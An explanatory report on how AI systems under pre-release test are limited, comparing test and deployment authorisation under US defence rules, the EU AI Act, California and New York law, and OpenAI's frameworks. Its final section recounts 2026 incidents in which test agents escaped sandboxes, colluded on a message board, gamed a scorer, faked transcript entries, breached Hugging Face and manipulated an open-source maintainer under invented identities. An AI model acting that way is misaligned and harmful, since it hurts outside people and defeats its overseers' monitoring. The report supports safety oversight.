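# Limiting AI systems under test: access rules, safeguards and controlled review before release

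## What it means to limit a system under test

AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups test AI models before release. Until someone approves a model for ordinary use, the model, its tools and the software around it are together called a system under test. Such a system can already do harm, either because people misuse it or because it takes actions nobody asked for. Testers therefore set test limits, which determine who may use the system, what it can access, what happens to its outputs, and for what purpose and how long people may run it.

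### A security exercise on a closed network

Suppose a developer wants to know how much of a computer break-in an unreleased model could carry out unaided. Its engineers build a replica of a small company's network, with a few dozen machines, some known weaknesses and a file hidden on one machine. They give the model a command line, tell it to find the file and leave it to work. A model used in this way is an agent. Agents plan a course of action, use tools and carry out tasks, according to the definition in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources on a joint international testing exercise. An agent's mistake can be a command that a machine has already executed, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a bad answer that a person may or may not act on.

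A program called the harness connects the model to the command line. It passes the model instructions, runs the commands the model produces, returns the results and keeps a record. How far the agent gets depends on the harness as well as the model. In an update on harnesses, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) likewise attributes capability to the whole engineered system rather than the model alone. So a decision to allow a model in a plain harness gives little assurance about the same model in a better one. ASD also uses the term more broadly in its November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, where a "testing harness" includes the controls, monitoring and workflows staff use to manage the whole test.

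The replica network runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. If the sandbox works, nothing in the replica can reach the internet or the developer's systems.

A released model would normally carry safeguards, which are measures that block or reduce harmful behaviour. Some are part of the model, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Others surround it, and many of these depend on a classifier, a program that labels inputs, outputs or internal activity as acceptable or not and can block or report what it finds. In the exercise, safeguards interfere with the measurement because an agent that refuses the first step scores zero, and the engineers learn nothing about its skill. ASD wrote its guidance partly for tests in which organisations reduce or disable a model's safeguards to see the full extent of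 its cyber capabilities. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, researchers often use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the released versions. The system in the sandbox can therefore be more dangerous than the product customers receive.

So far this is an evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. If the engineers instead spent the week trying to get an attack past the classifier, to find and fix the weakness, they would be red-teaming. The distinction affects the set-up because an evaluation of skill may need the classifier off, while red-teaming the classifier needs it on.

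Before anyone starts the agent, the engineers write down the limits:

- **Who may use it.** Four named members of staff hold credentials for the agent, and nobody else does.
- **What it can reach.** The agent can reach the replica machines and nothing more.
- **What happens to its outputs.** These include working attack code as well as text. They go into a store that only the four can open, and nobody may run the code elsewhere.
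- **For what purpose.** The four may measure intrusion skill. If one of them would like the agent to look for flaws in the developer's real payroll system, that needs a separate decision.
- **For how long.** The credentials lapse after ten days, and an engineer shuts the replica down.

A test authorisation is a decision that a named system may run for a stated purpose, under stated limits and until a stated date. An out-of-scope action is anything the system does that the authorisation did not permit. Purpose is probably the hardest of the five limits to enforce by technical means, because a login can show who is using the agent but not why. Somebody has to read the records to find that out.

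### Misuse by people and unintended action by the system

An engineer who copies the attack code and sells it is misusing the system, and so is an outsider who obtains a login. Unintended action can occur even when the operators are honest and have given the agent a proper instruction. For example, the agent fails to find the file, tries a neighbouring address and begins to probe a machine that was never part of the exercise. The same five limits affect these two dangers very differently.

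| Limit | Effect on misuse by people | Effect on unintended action by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Keeps out strangers and unvetted staff | Almost none; a trustworthy operator can start an agent that goes astray |
| What it can reach | Partial; a person can still carry results out by hand | The main barrier, as long as the isolation holds |
| What happens to its outputs | Keeps attack code from people who would use it | Useful where a person reviews an output before it takes effect, useless for commands that run at once |
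| For what purpose | Gives grounds to refuse or punish a use | Weak; the agent may overstep while pursuing the permitted purpose |
| For how long | Ends the life of a stolen or forgotten login | Caps the damage but does not prevent it |

Both kinds of mismatch occurred in 2026. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, partly through a contractor's access. Anthropic said it was investigating. Even a perfect sandbox would not have stopped them, because they got in the same way users do. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents in an AISI cyber evaluation went beyond their task and acted against real people, using internet access the testers had given them. Stricter vetting of the testers would not have prevented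 this.

Safeguards inside the model are also not enough. Refusal training mainly deals with harmful requests, so it may not stop an agent from taking a harmful shortcut towards a harmless goal. ASD cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in August 2026, because such controls can be bypassed or prove insufficient in higher-risk settings.

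Each of the two dangers can also worsen the other. A malicious insider could strip a model's safety filters and direct it at a target, as in one scenario Transformer describes. An agent with its own aims might also persuade or coerce people into helping it. A list of trusted operators and a sandbox are therefore not fully independent protections, because the operators are usually the people who can open the sandbox.

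### Why a test is itself a risk

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues for treating unreleased models as hazardous. It gives three ways in which a powerful model could endanger the public while its developer merely possesses it or uses it in-house. Ordinary products differ because their main danger is to consumers, who encounter them only after sale, so manufacturers can crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards just before release. METR observes that developers' safety policies had largely adopted the same practice of checking just before release.

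One danger is theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Whoever copies them can run the model. A test before release does little to reduce this danger, which METR added in a footnote is also the hardest to undo. A developer can end misuse by customers by withdrawing the model from its public service, and can end the risks of in-house use by stopping that use, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. In the security exercise, the ten-day limit applies to the agent's activity and does not change the risk of theft.

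METR's second concern was that employees might secretly misuse a model for their own ideological or practical ends. The third was that a model might pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company's control. METR thought this could begin as early as training. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares the situation to research on dangerous pathogens and to nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report published three months later, made a related case about internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff use unreleased models for practical work. It argued that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and that governance of this use appeared to be absent.

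METR concluded that developers should test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and should secure the weights before building anything more powerful. It did not say that testing is dangerous, but its argument implies this, because evaluating a model means using it internally, and the security exercise does so with safeguards down and attack tools available. Still, a ten-day exercise under observation seems a small risk compared with months of everyday use by staff, and leaving a model untested does not seem to make it safer. METR itself regards testing before release as probably necessary, though insufficient. The argument therefore supports limits on tests. The earlier the test, the less anyone knows about the model, so testers have to set those limits according to what it might be able to do.

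In January 2025, the claim that models under test could take harmful actions of their own was largely a forecast. By late 2026 there was clear public confirmation of it. OpenAI said that its systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described Anthropic models that had also left internal tests and hacked companies. The more extreme possibility, that agents set themselves up to run without human knowledge, rests on a judgement about what they are able to do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal version of this.

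Evidence shows that model weights are exposed to theft. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that reviews had found Anthropic's and OpenAI's protection of their weights insufficient against sophisticated attacks (*Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers*, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). That level suggests that their defences would stop conventional attackers but not technically advanced states. Anthropic had conceded much the same in its August risk report, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A thief could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards.

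None of this reporting describes the theft of a frontier model. The closest case is Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other firms and was breached twice in October 2026. Accounts of the losses differ. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists datasets and "other AI-related data". UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* mentions partially created AI models, and Inc. Russia includes model weights. None of them names a frontier developer's unreleased system among the losses.

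Copying a publicly available model through its outputs is also often called theft, though it requires no access to weights or to anything unreleased. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese firms in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, allegedly to train other models on its answers.

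Misuse by a developer's own staff is the least documented of METR's concerns. In July 2026, Transformer still described it as something people with privileged access might do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the same concern and says that policymakers and the public have little visibility into internal use. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such misuse hasn't happened, since the company involved would often be the only party able to report it. Transformer also notes that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose one incident with an unreleased model.

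### From staged release to structured access

Developers withheld parts of their systems well before they had agents to contain. In 2019 OpenAI trained its text generator GPT-2 in several sizes and at first shared only the smaller ones, believing they would be less useful for tasks such as writing convincing fake news. This method is known as staged release. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) pointed out that size is a crude control, since the smaller models were also worse at harmless tasks, and that anyone who downloaded a copy could modify it. Shevlane classed the episode as selective disclosure, which means publishing some information about a system and withholding the rest, and argued that this suits dual-use technology badly because no amount of information enables only the good uses. For instance, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of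 code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the full system. Developers also cannot recall information once it is out, and recipients can pass it on.

Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. The early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and opened to approved users, with rules on permitted applications and the power to cut off anyone who broke them. Shevlane called such rules "use controls" and summarized their scope as "who, what, when, where, why, how?", a list similar to the five limits of a test. The chapter was about deployed systems, but controlled access has since extended to unreleased ones. METR's progress report for March to June 2026 describes access to the most capable internal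 models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR used for an independent assessment of catastrophic risk. Shevlane's scheme only partly fits such systems, because most of its controls stand between the user and the model. That was reasonable for GPT-3, which returned text, but an agent with a command line also needs a barrier between the model and the machines around it.

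## How permission to test differs from permission to deploy

If the security exercise goes to plan, the four engineers will have measured the agent's skill, locked away the attack code and switched off the replica network. To sell the agent, or to let colleagues run it on the company's real systems, they would still need a deployment authorisation, which is a decision that a defined group of users may put a system to ordinary use. The same manager might decide on testing and deployment in the same week, but these are separate decisions based on different evidence.

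| | Test authorisation | Deployment authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May these people run this system for this purpose, inside these limits? | May this group of users have the system for ordinary work? |
| Evidence needed beforehand | That the limits will hold even if the system proves very capable and behaves badly | Test results for the system itself, and proof that its safeguards work |
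| Who may be exposed | Named testers, and outsiders only under special conditions | All the users, and anyone their use affects |
| How long it lasts | Days or months, up to a stated date | Often open-ended, sometimes with a date for renewal |
| Who signs | Whoever answers for the test, sometimes with a public authority | A senior leader of the organisation that releases or runs the system, and for some products an outside body |
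| What happens when it expires | The testers stop and lose access; further testing needs a new decision | The owner reassesses and renews, or withdraws the system |

A test authorisation is short because the person who signs it knows little about the system. Its end date ensures that somebody reviews the decision once there are results. A deployment authorisation is based on more knowledge and can last longer, but a change to the system can make that knowledge outdated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, therefore applies again when a change, such as releasing a model's weights, makes the earlier assessment outdated.

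### Why a test cannot wait for its own results

If the manager refused to approve the security exercise until someone had shown that the agent was bad at break-ins, the exercise could never begin. The same goes for any test of a dangerous ability.

She can ask for evidence about the limits. Before anyone switches the agent on, an engineer can show that the replica has no route to the internet, that only four people can open the store and that the stop command works. The company can rehearse with an older model whose abilities it already knows. She has to assume the worst that seems realistic about the new agent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, describes a similar practice. OpenAI has treated models as past a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence.

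This argument excuses missing evidence only when nobody can get that evidence in a safer way. If a smaller test on three machines would answer part of the question, the manager can insist on seeing those results first. Drug regulation is similar. A company does not have to prove that a medicine works before the first volunteer takes it, but it must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

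Evidence that the limits will hold also depends partly on the system, because a sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more skilful one. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment, which shows how well the barriers hold against the best attackers it has. The next model may be better than those, and this leaves some risk that no advance evidence can remove. The manager can only keep that risk small by making the test short and putting little within the agent's reach.

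### Interim authorisation to test in US defence

The US Department of Defense has long separated permission to test a computer system on its networks from permission to operate it there. An authorising official, a senior person who accepts the security risk on the department's behalf, can sign an interim authorisation to test or an authorisation to operate. The department set out the difference in the 2014 version of its instruction 8510.01, on managing risk in information technology.

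An interim authorisation to test lets a project run a system in a live environment, or on live data, to meet specific test objectives that it could not practically meet elsewhere. The authorisation normally lasts less than 90 days and should end when the testing ends. During that time, nobody may use the system for operational purposes. For example, a new supply program could read real stock records for eight weeks, but no unit could order spare parts through it.

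An authorisation to operate allows the ordering. The official signs it after reviewing an assessment of the system's security controls and judging the remaining risk acceptable. Under the 2014 instruction, it lasted up to three years, or longer if the system had an approved continuous monitoring programme.

The instruction also avoided a circular requirement for evidence. A project had to test and satisfy all applicable security controls before it went into the live environment, except those it could test only there. The exception was narrow, and the project had to show which controls needed live conditions.

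Applied to AI, the practice leaves a gap: it requires no interim authorisation for a test in an isolated laboratory, yet with a capable agent that test may itself be the dangerous step. Officials designed the practice for the security of conventional software, where the main fear is that an attacker gets in or data leaks out.

### Testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes between laboratory and live conditions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act after this year's amendments, still contains the exclusion. The exclusion would cover the security exercise. Other Union law still applies, so a developer that uses customers' personal data in a test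 must comply with data protection rules.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Such testing does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if the organiser meets all the legal conditions. A company that ignores those conditions therefore risks having legally deployed its system, even if it calls the work a test.

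For tests outside an official regulatory sandbox (a supervised programme, which is a different thing from the technical sandbox around an agent), those conditions stand in the European Union's *Article 60*. They apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The main ones are these:

- **Plan.** The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, writes a plan that describes the aims and methods of the test, the places and people it will involve, its duration and how staff will monitor it. The national market surveillance authority must approve the test and the plan. If it has not answered within 30 days, its silence counts as approval, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
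- **Consent.** The people on whom the provider tests the system must give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The police may do without consent where asking for it would prevent the test, but then the test must not have any negative effect on those people.
- **Time limit.** The test may last no longer than its aims require and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
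- **Reversibility.** It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions effectively.

Article 60 also requires a provider that tests a system with an organisation that would use it to agree with that organisation in writing on their roles and responsibilities. The Act's outright prohibitions apply throughout testing.

Suppose a bank tests an unreleased credit-scoring system on real applicants. The applicants agree to take part, an employee can overturn any refusal, and after six months the bank stops or explains why it needs longer. Nobody has to show in advance that the scores are accurate and fair, because the trial is meant to find that out.

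The reversibility condition fits this case well because someone can reverse a refusal of credit. But agents can take actions that no one can undo, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, so the condition suits them poorly. An agent in such a test would probably have to propose its actions and wait for a person to carry them out, at least where the effects are lasting.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act to let companies test more kinds of systems in this way. Article 60 originally covered only the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in Annex III. It now also covers AI in products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. For the products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, the new *Article 60a* lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests. A state that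 wants to allow them must first adopt a framework for them, alone or with other states.

*Article 60a* also addresses the circular-evidence problem. Tests must comply with the sector's own safety laws, except to the extent that an exemption is necessary to enable the testing. Without this exception, a rule requiring full approval before a vehicle goes on a road could block the road test that the approval depends on.

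The rules on real-world testing became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, but the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems themselves. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. For sixteen months, the Act therefore seems to impose more duties on a company that tests a hiring system on the public under Article 60 than on one that puts it on sale. Other laws on discrimination and data protection narrow the difference, and the later duties still give companies a reason to test early.

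These rules are hard to apply to an unreleased general-purpose model because it may have no single intended purpose that would make it high-risk. Pre-release work on such models falls under the exclusion in Article 2(8). The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Kwon and Casper note that it commits signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks over the model's whole life, and to have a safety framework in place before the model reaches the market.

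### How California and New York define deployment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines deploying such a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model, so a developer that asks METR to examine an unreleased model has not deployed it by giving METR access.

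A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, but it can give outside evaluators access without publishing one. The word "primary" leaves some room for argument. If a company gives a business partner a model for three months and receives both a bug report and a share of the partner's revenue, it would have to say whether testing or revenue was the main purpose.

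New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the version the state legislature passed in June 2025, "deploy" covered a developer's own use of a model as well as making it available to others, except for training, evaluation or complying with the law. Amendments in 2026 rewrote the act to largely follow California's law, so "deploy" should now mean, as it does in California, making a model available to third parties for purposes other than evaluation.

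Neither California nor New York issues permits for testing or releasing a model. A developer in California has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report certain events. Some of these duties apply well before release. According to Kwon and Casper, both laws require quarterly summaries about internal use, and developers must report safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They also find that the laws leave key terms undefined, including what it means to use a model "extensively" in-house.

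SB 53 also treats evaluation specially in its definition of a reportable incident. Such an incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception inside an evaluation that the developer designed to elicit it. That seems right, since developers would have a reason to run fewer of these tests if they had to report every time one elicited deception.

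### High and Critical capability at OpenAI

OpenAI makes the same distinction inside a single company. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It defines two levels of capability in each area, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

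In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a general instruction.

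When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. During development, the company needs appropriate security controls, chiefly to protect the model from theft and tampering. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model, so the requirements for testing are almost as strict as those for deployment.

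A model that OpenAI rates High for cybersecurity capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's rules therefore include a step between testing and release that SB 53's definition of "deploy" lacks.

For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When the company wrote this, it had no model at that level and expected to revise the framework before it had one. The requirement runs into the circular-evidence problem, because only testing can establish whether a model is Critical and the halt has no exception for tests.

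Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026, after strong results in early evaluations, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, without waiting for a final classification. It confirmed the Critical rating at the start of September.

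OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives a fuller account. Some training and evaluation of Astra already met the new requirements. A significant number of jobs stayed on hold until engineers had moved them into better-protected environments, with priority given to safety and alignment work. OpenAI thus lifted the halt job by job, as the limits around each one became strong enough. This is a sensible way out of the circle because the tests that would settle the question can go ahead under the strictest limits.

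It is also looser than the 2025 wording, which required OpenAI to specify a Critical standard before continuing. The August post describes stricter requirements for isolation and monitoring but doesn't present them as that standard. An outsider would have trouble telling whether OpenAI had met its own rule or replaced it.

In the same post, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, went further, arguing that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to codify this. By November, OpenAI was describing three stages: research in sandboxed environments, practical use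 by employees, and release to outsiders. It required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next.

OpenAI's other rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, separates the permissions less clearly. Once the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, the company may approve a model for continued development and internal use, and may also deploy it. One finding about risk can support all of these decisions. But the remaining risk can be far lower when forty researchers use a model on an isolated network than when millions of customers use it, so a finding that the risk is acceptable means little unless it states the setting.

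### Two mistaken inferences

When a government body tests a system, people sometimes conclude that the government has approved it. Company announcements can encourage this even when everything in them is true. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment. If OpenAI later released the model, a reader could easily assume that the agencies had cleared it.

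Under OpenAI's rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, which may include outside evaluations, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The rules do not give outside testers or government officials a role in approving deployment. Britain's AISI, which tests unreleased models for several developers, is not a regulator, as the UK government said when it founded the institute in 2023.

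Officials may also have tested a helpful-only variant, in which case their results are little evidence of how well the released safeguards work. And the description "evaluated by a government institute" still applies to a model if the institute found it alarming.

A model's release after official testing is still some evidence that the government gave no clear private warning against it, since a developer would probably hesitate to ignore one. The evidence is weak because the testers may have had only a few days or looked at only one kind of risk, and because the public usually cannot see what they advised.

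What a public authority's formal approval means depends on what it approved. Under Article 60, the authority approves a test and its plan. If it does not respond within 30 days, the law can treat the test as approved even if no official has read the plan. The company cannot present this approval as a judgement on the system. An authorisation to operate from the US defence department does approve a system, but only for the department's own use and based on its own tolerance for risk.

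A system may need permission even if nobody has deployed it, though the wording of the laws can suggest otherwise. The EU exclusion lasts until a system reaches the market or goes into service, SB 53 defines deployment as giving third parties access, and a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines it as release outside the developer's custody, according to Kwon and Casper.

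An exemption from one statute does not exempt a company from the others. If an agent on the closed network found a way out and broke into a hospital's server, the hospital's legal position would be the same whether or not the agent was on sale. A company may also wrongly believe that it is exempt. "Putting into service" in the EU Act includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a model that staff rely on every day may no longer qualify for the research exclusion, even if no customer has seen it. Kwon and Casper consider the boundary between research and putting into service unclear, and count it among several gaps in the rules on internal deployment.

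OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. This is another reason to require a decision before deployment.

Where the law requires no permit, permission has to come from inside the company, and some of it can be automatic. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced for its research computers in November 2026. Researchers must link every job that runs an agent to an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work is safe enough in its setting. Each job receives an identification number, and whenever it needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has withdrawn the authorisation, the model produces no more output for that job. These requirements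 apply to models that may have no users outside the research staff.

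## How test limits failed in 2026

Before OpenAI introduced Control Room, operators had described four cases from 2026 in which a system under test acted outside its limits and reached real computers or real people. OpenAI ran the tests in two cases, and the UK's AISI ran them in one. The fourth covers several evaluations that the testing firm Irregular built for AI developers, including Anthropic. Most of the evidence comes from the operators, who chose what to publish.

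### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July

The largest case involved an evaluation much like the security exercise on the closed network. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks, each of which asks an agent to turn a software weakness into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a "flag". In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI left out the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

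According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company meant each agent to work in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no contact with other agents. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which it hosted on its research network. Artifactory fetched the packages that agents requested, so the agents never had to contact an outside site.

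In practice, the service connected agents that the sandboxes were meant to isolate. Many agents used the same login, so one could read what another had left there. The service could also reach the internet, and it had flaws nobody had yet discovered. An engineer who tested a single sandbox for a direct route to the internet would have found none.

The trouble began during training, about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

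| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for one another in the package service, then reached the internet through it | In late May an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 to 27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service during an ExploitGym run | An alert led responders to the run, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
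| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the compromise, rebuilt the service and told JFrog about the flaw; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again through a different flaw, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | The evaluations continued |
| 16 to 17 July | Still had access to OpenAI's package service | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
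| 19 to 20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led responders to stop the runs; the next day they linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach |

The agents first reached the internet through the package service 54 days before the decisive alert. A monitoring tool raised that alert over unusual activity by accounts linked to the service, not over Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. They linked the activity to Hugging Face only after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

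Detection was only part of the problem. By 27 June responders knew that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know the board existed or understand what the communication meant. The team that rebuilt the service closed the flaw it had found, but the agents found another within about a day of the restart. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) places much of the blame on monitoring and governance, and the dates support that reading. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

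Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. Agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud, database and messaging systems. Some private data ended up in public datasets. The research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data. Agents also misused exposed logins at other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

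### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

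Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on their search for solutions to copy. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag.

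METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway, largely because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, but OpenAI quotes some agents that called the activity unethical and refused to join.

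METR and OpenAI disagree on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked entries, which showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the fakes it saw were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scorer rather than people. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two organisations may be describing different logs. But if METR is right about the transcripts it received, a reviewer can't assume that a transcript shows what an agent did.

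OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the final week of that period. OpenAI excluded the training runs in May, the later attack on its own network and the quality of its response. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits for an OpenAI model and left much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. It also acknowledged that some of its drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions. The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did on the board, but not about why OpenAI took so long to stop them.

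### The UK AI Security Institute, 25 to 28 July

AISI made 122 runs with seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks much like the replica in the security exercise. It deliberately gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have it too. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it usually did in such tests.

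A sandbox kept the agents out of AISI's own systems, but people outside AISI had much less protection. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack) or to limit their use of the open internet. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

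AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind, so the actions were not independent failures.

An AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run its code.

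The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions were more limited. According to OpenAI, they involved opening accounts with outside network providers and exposing to the internet a server that held attack code. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had queried the server.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

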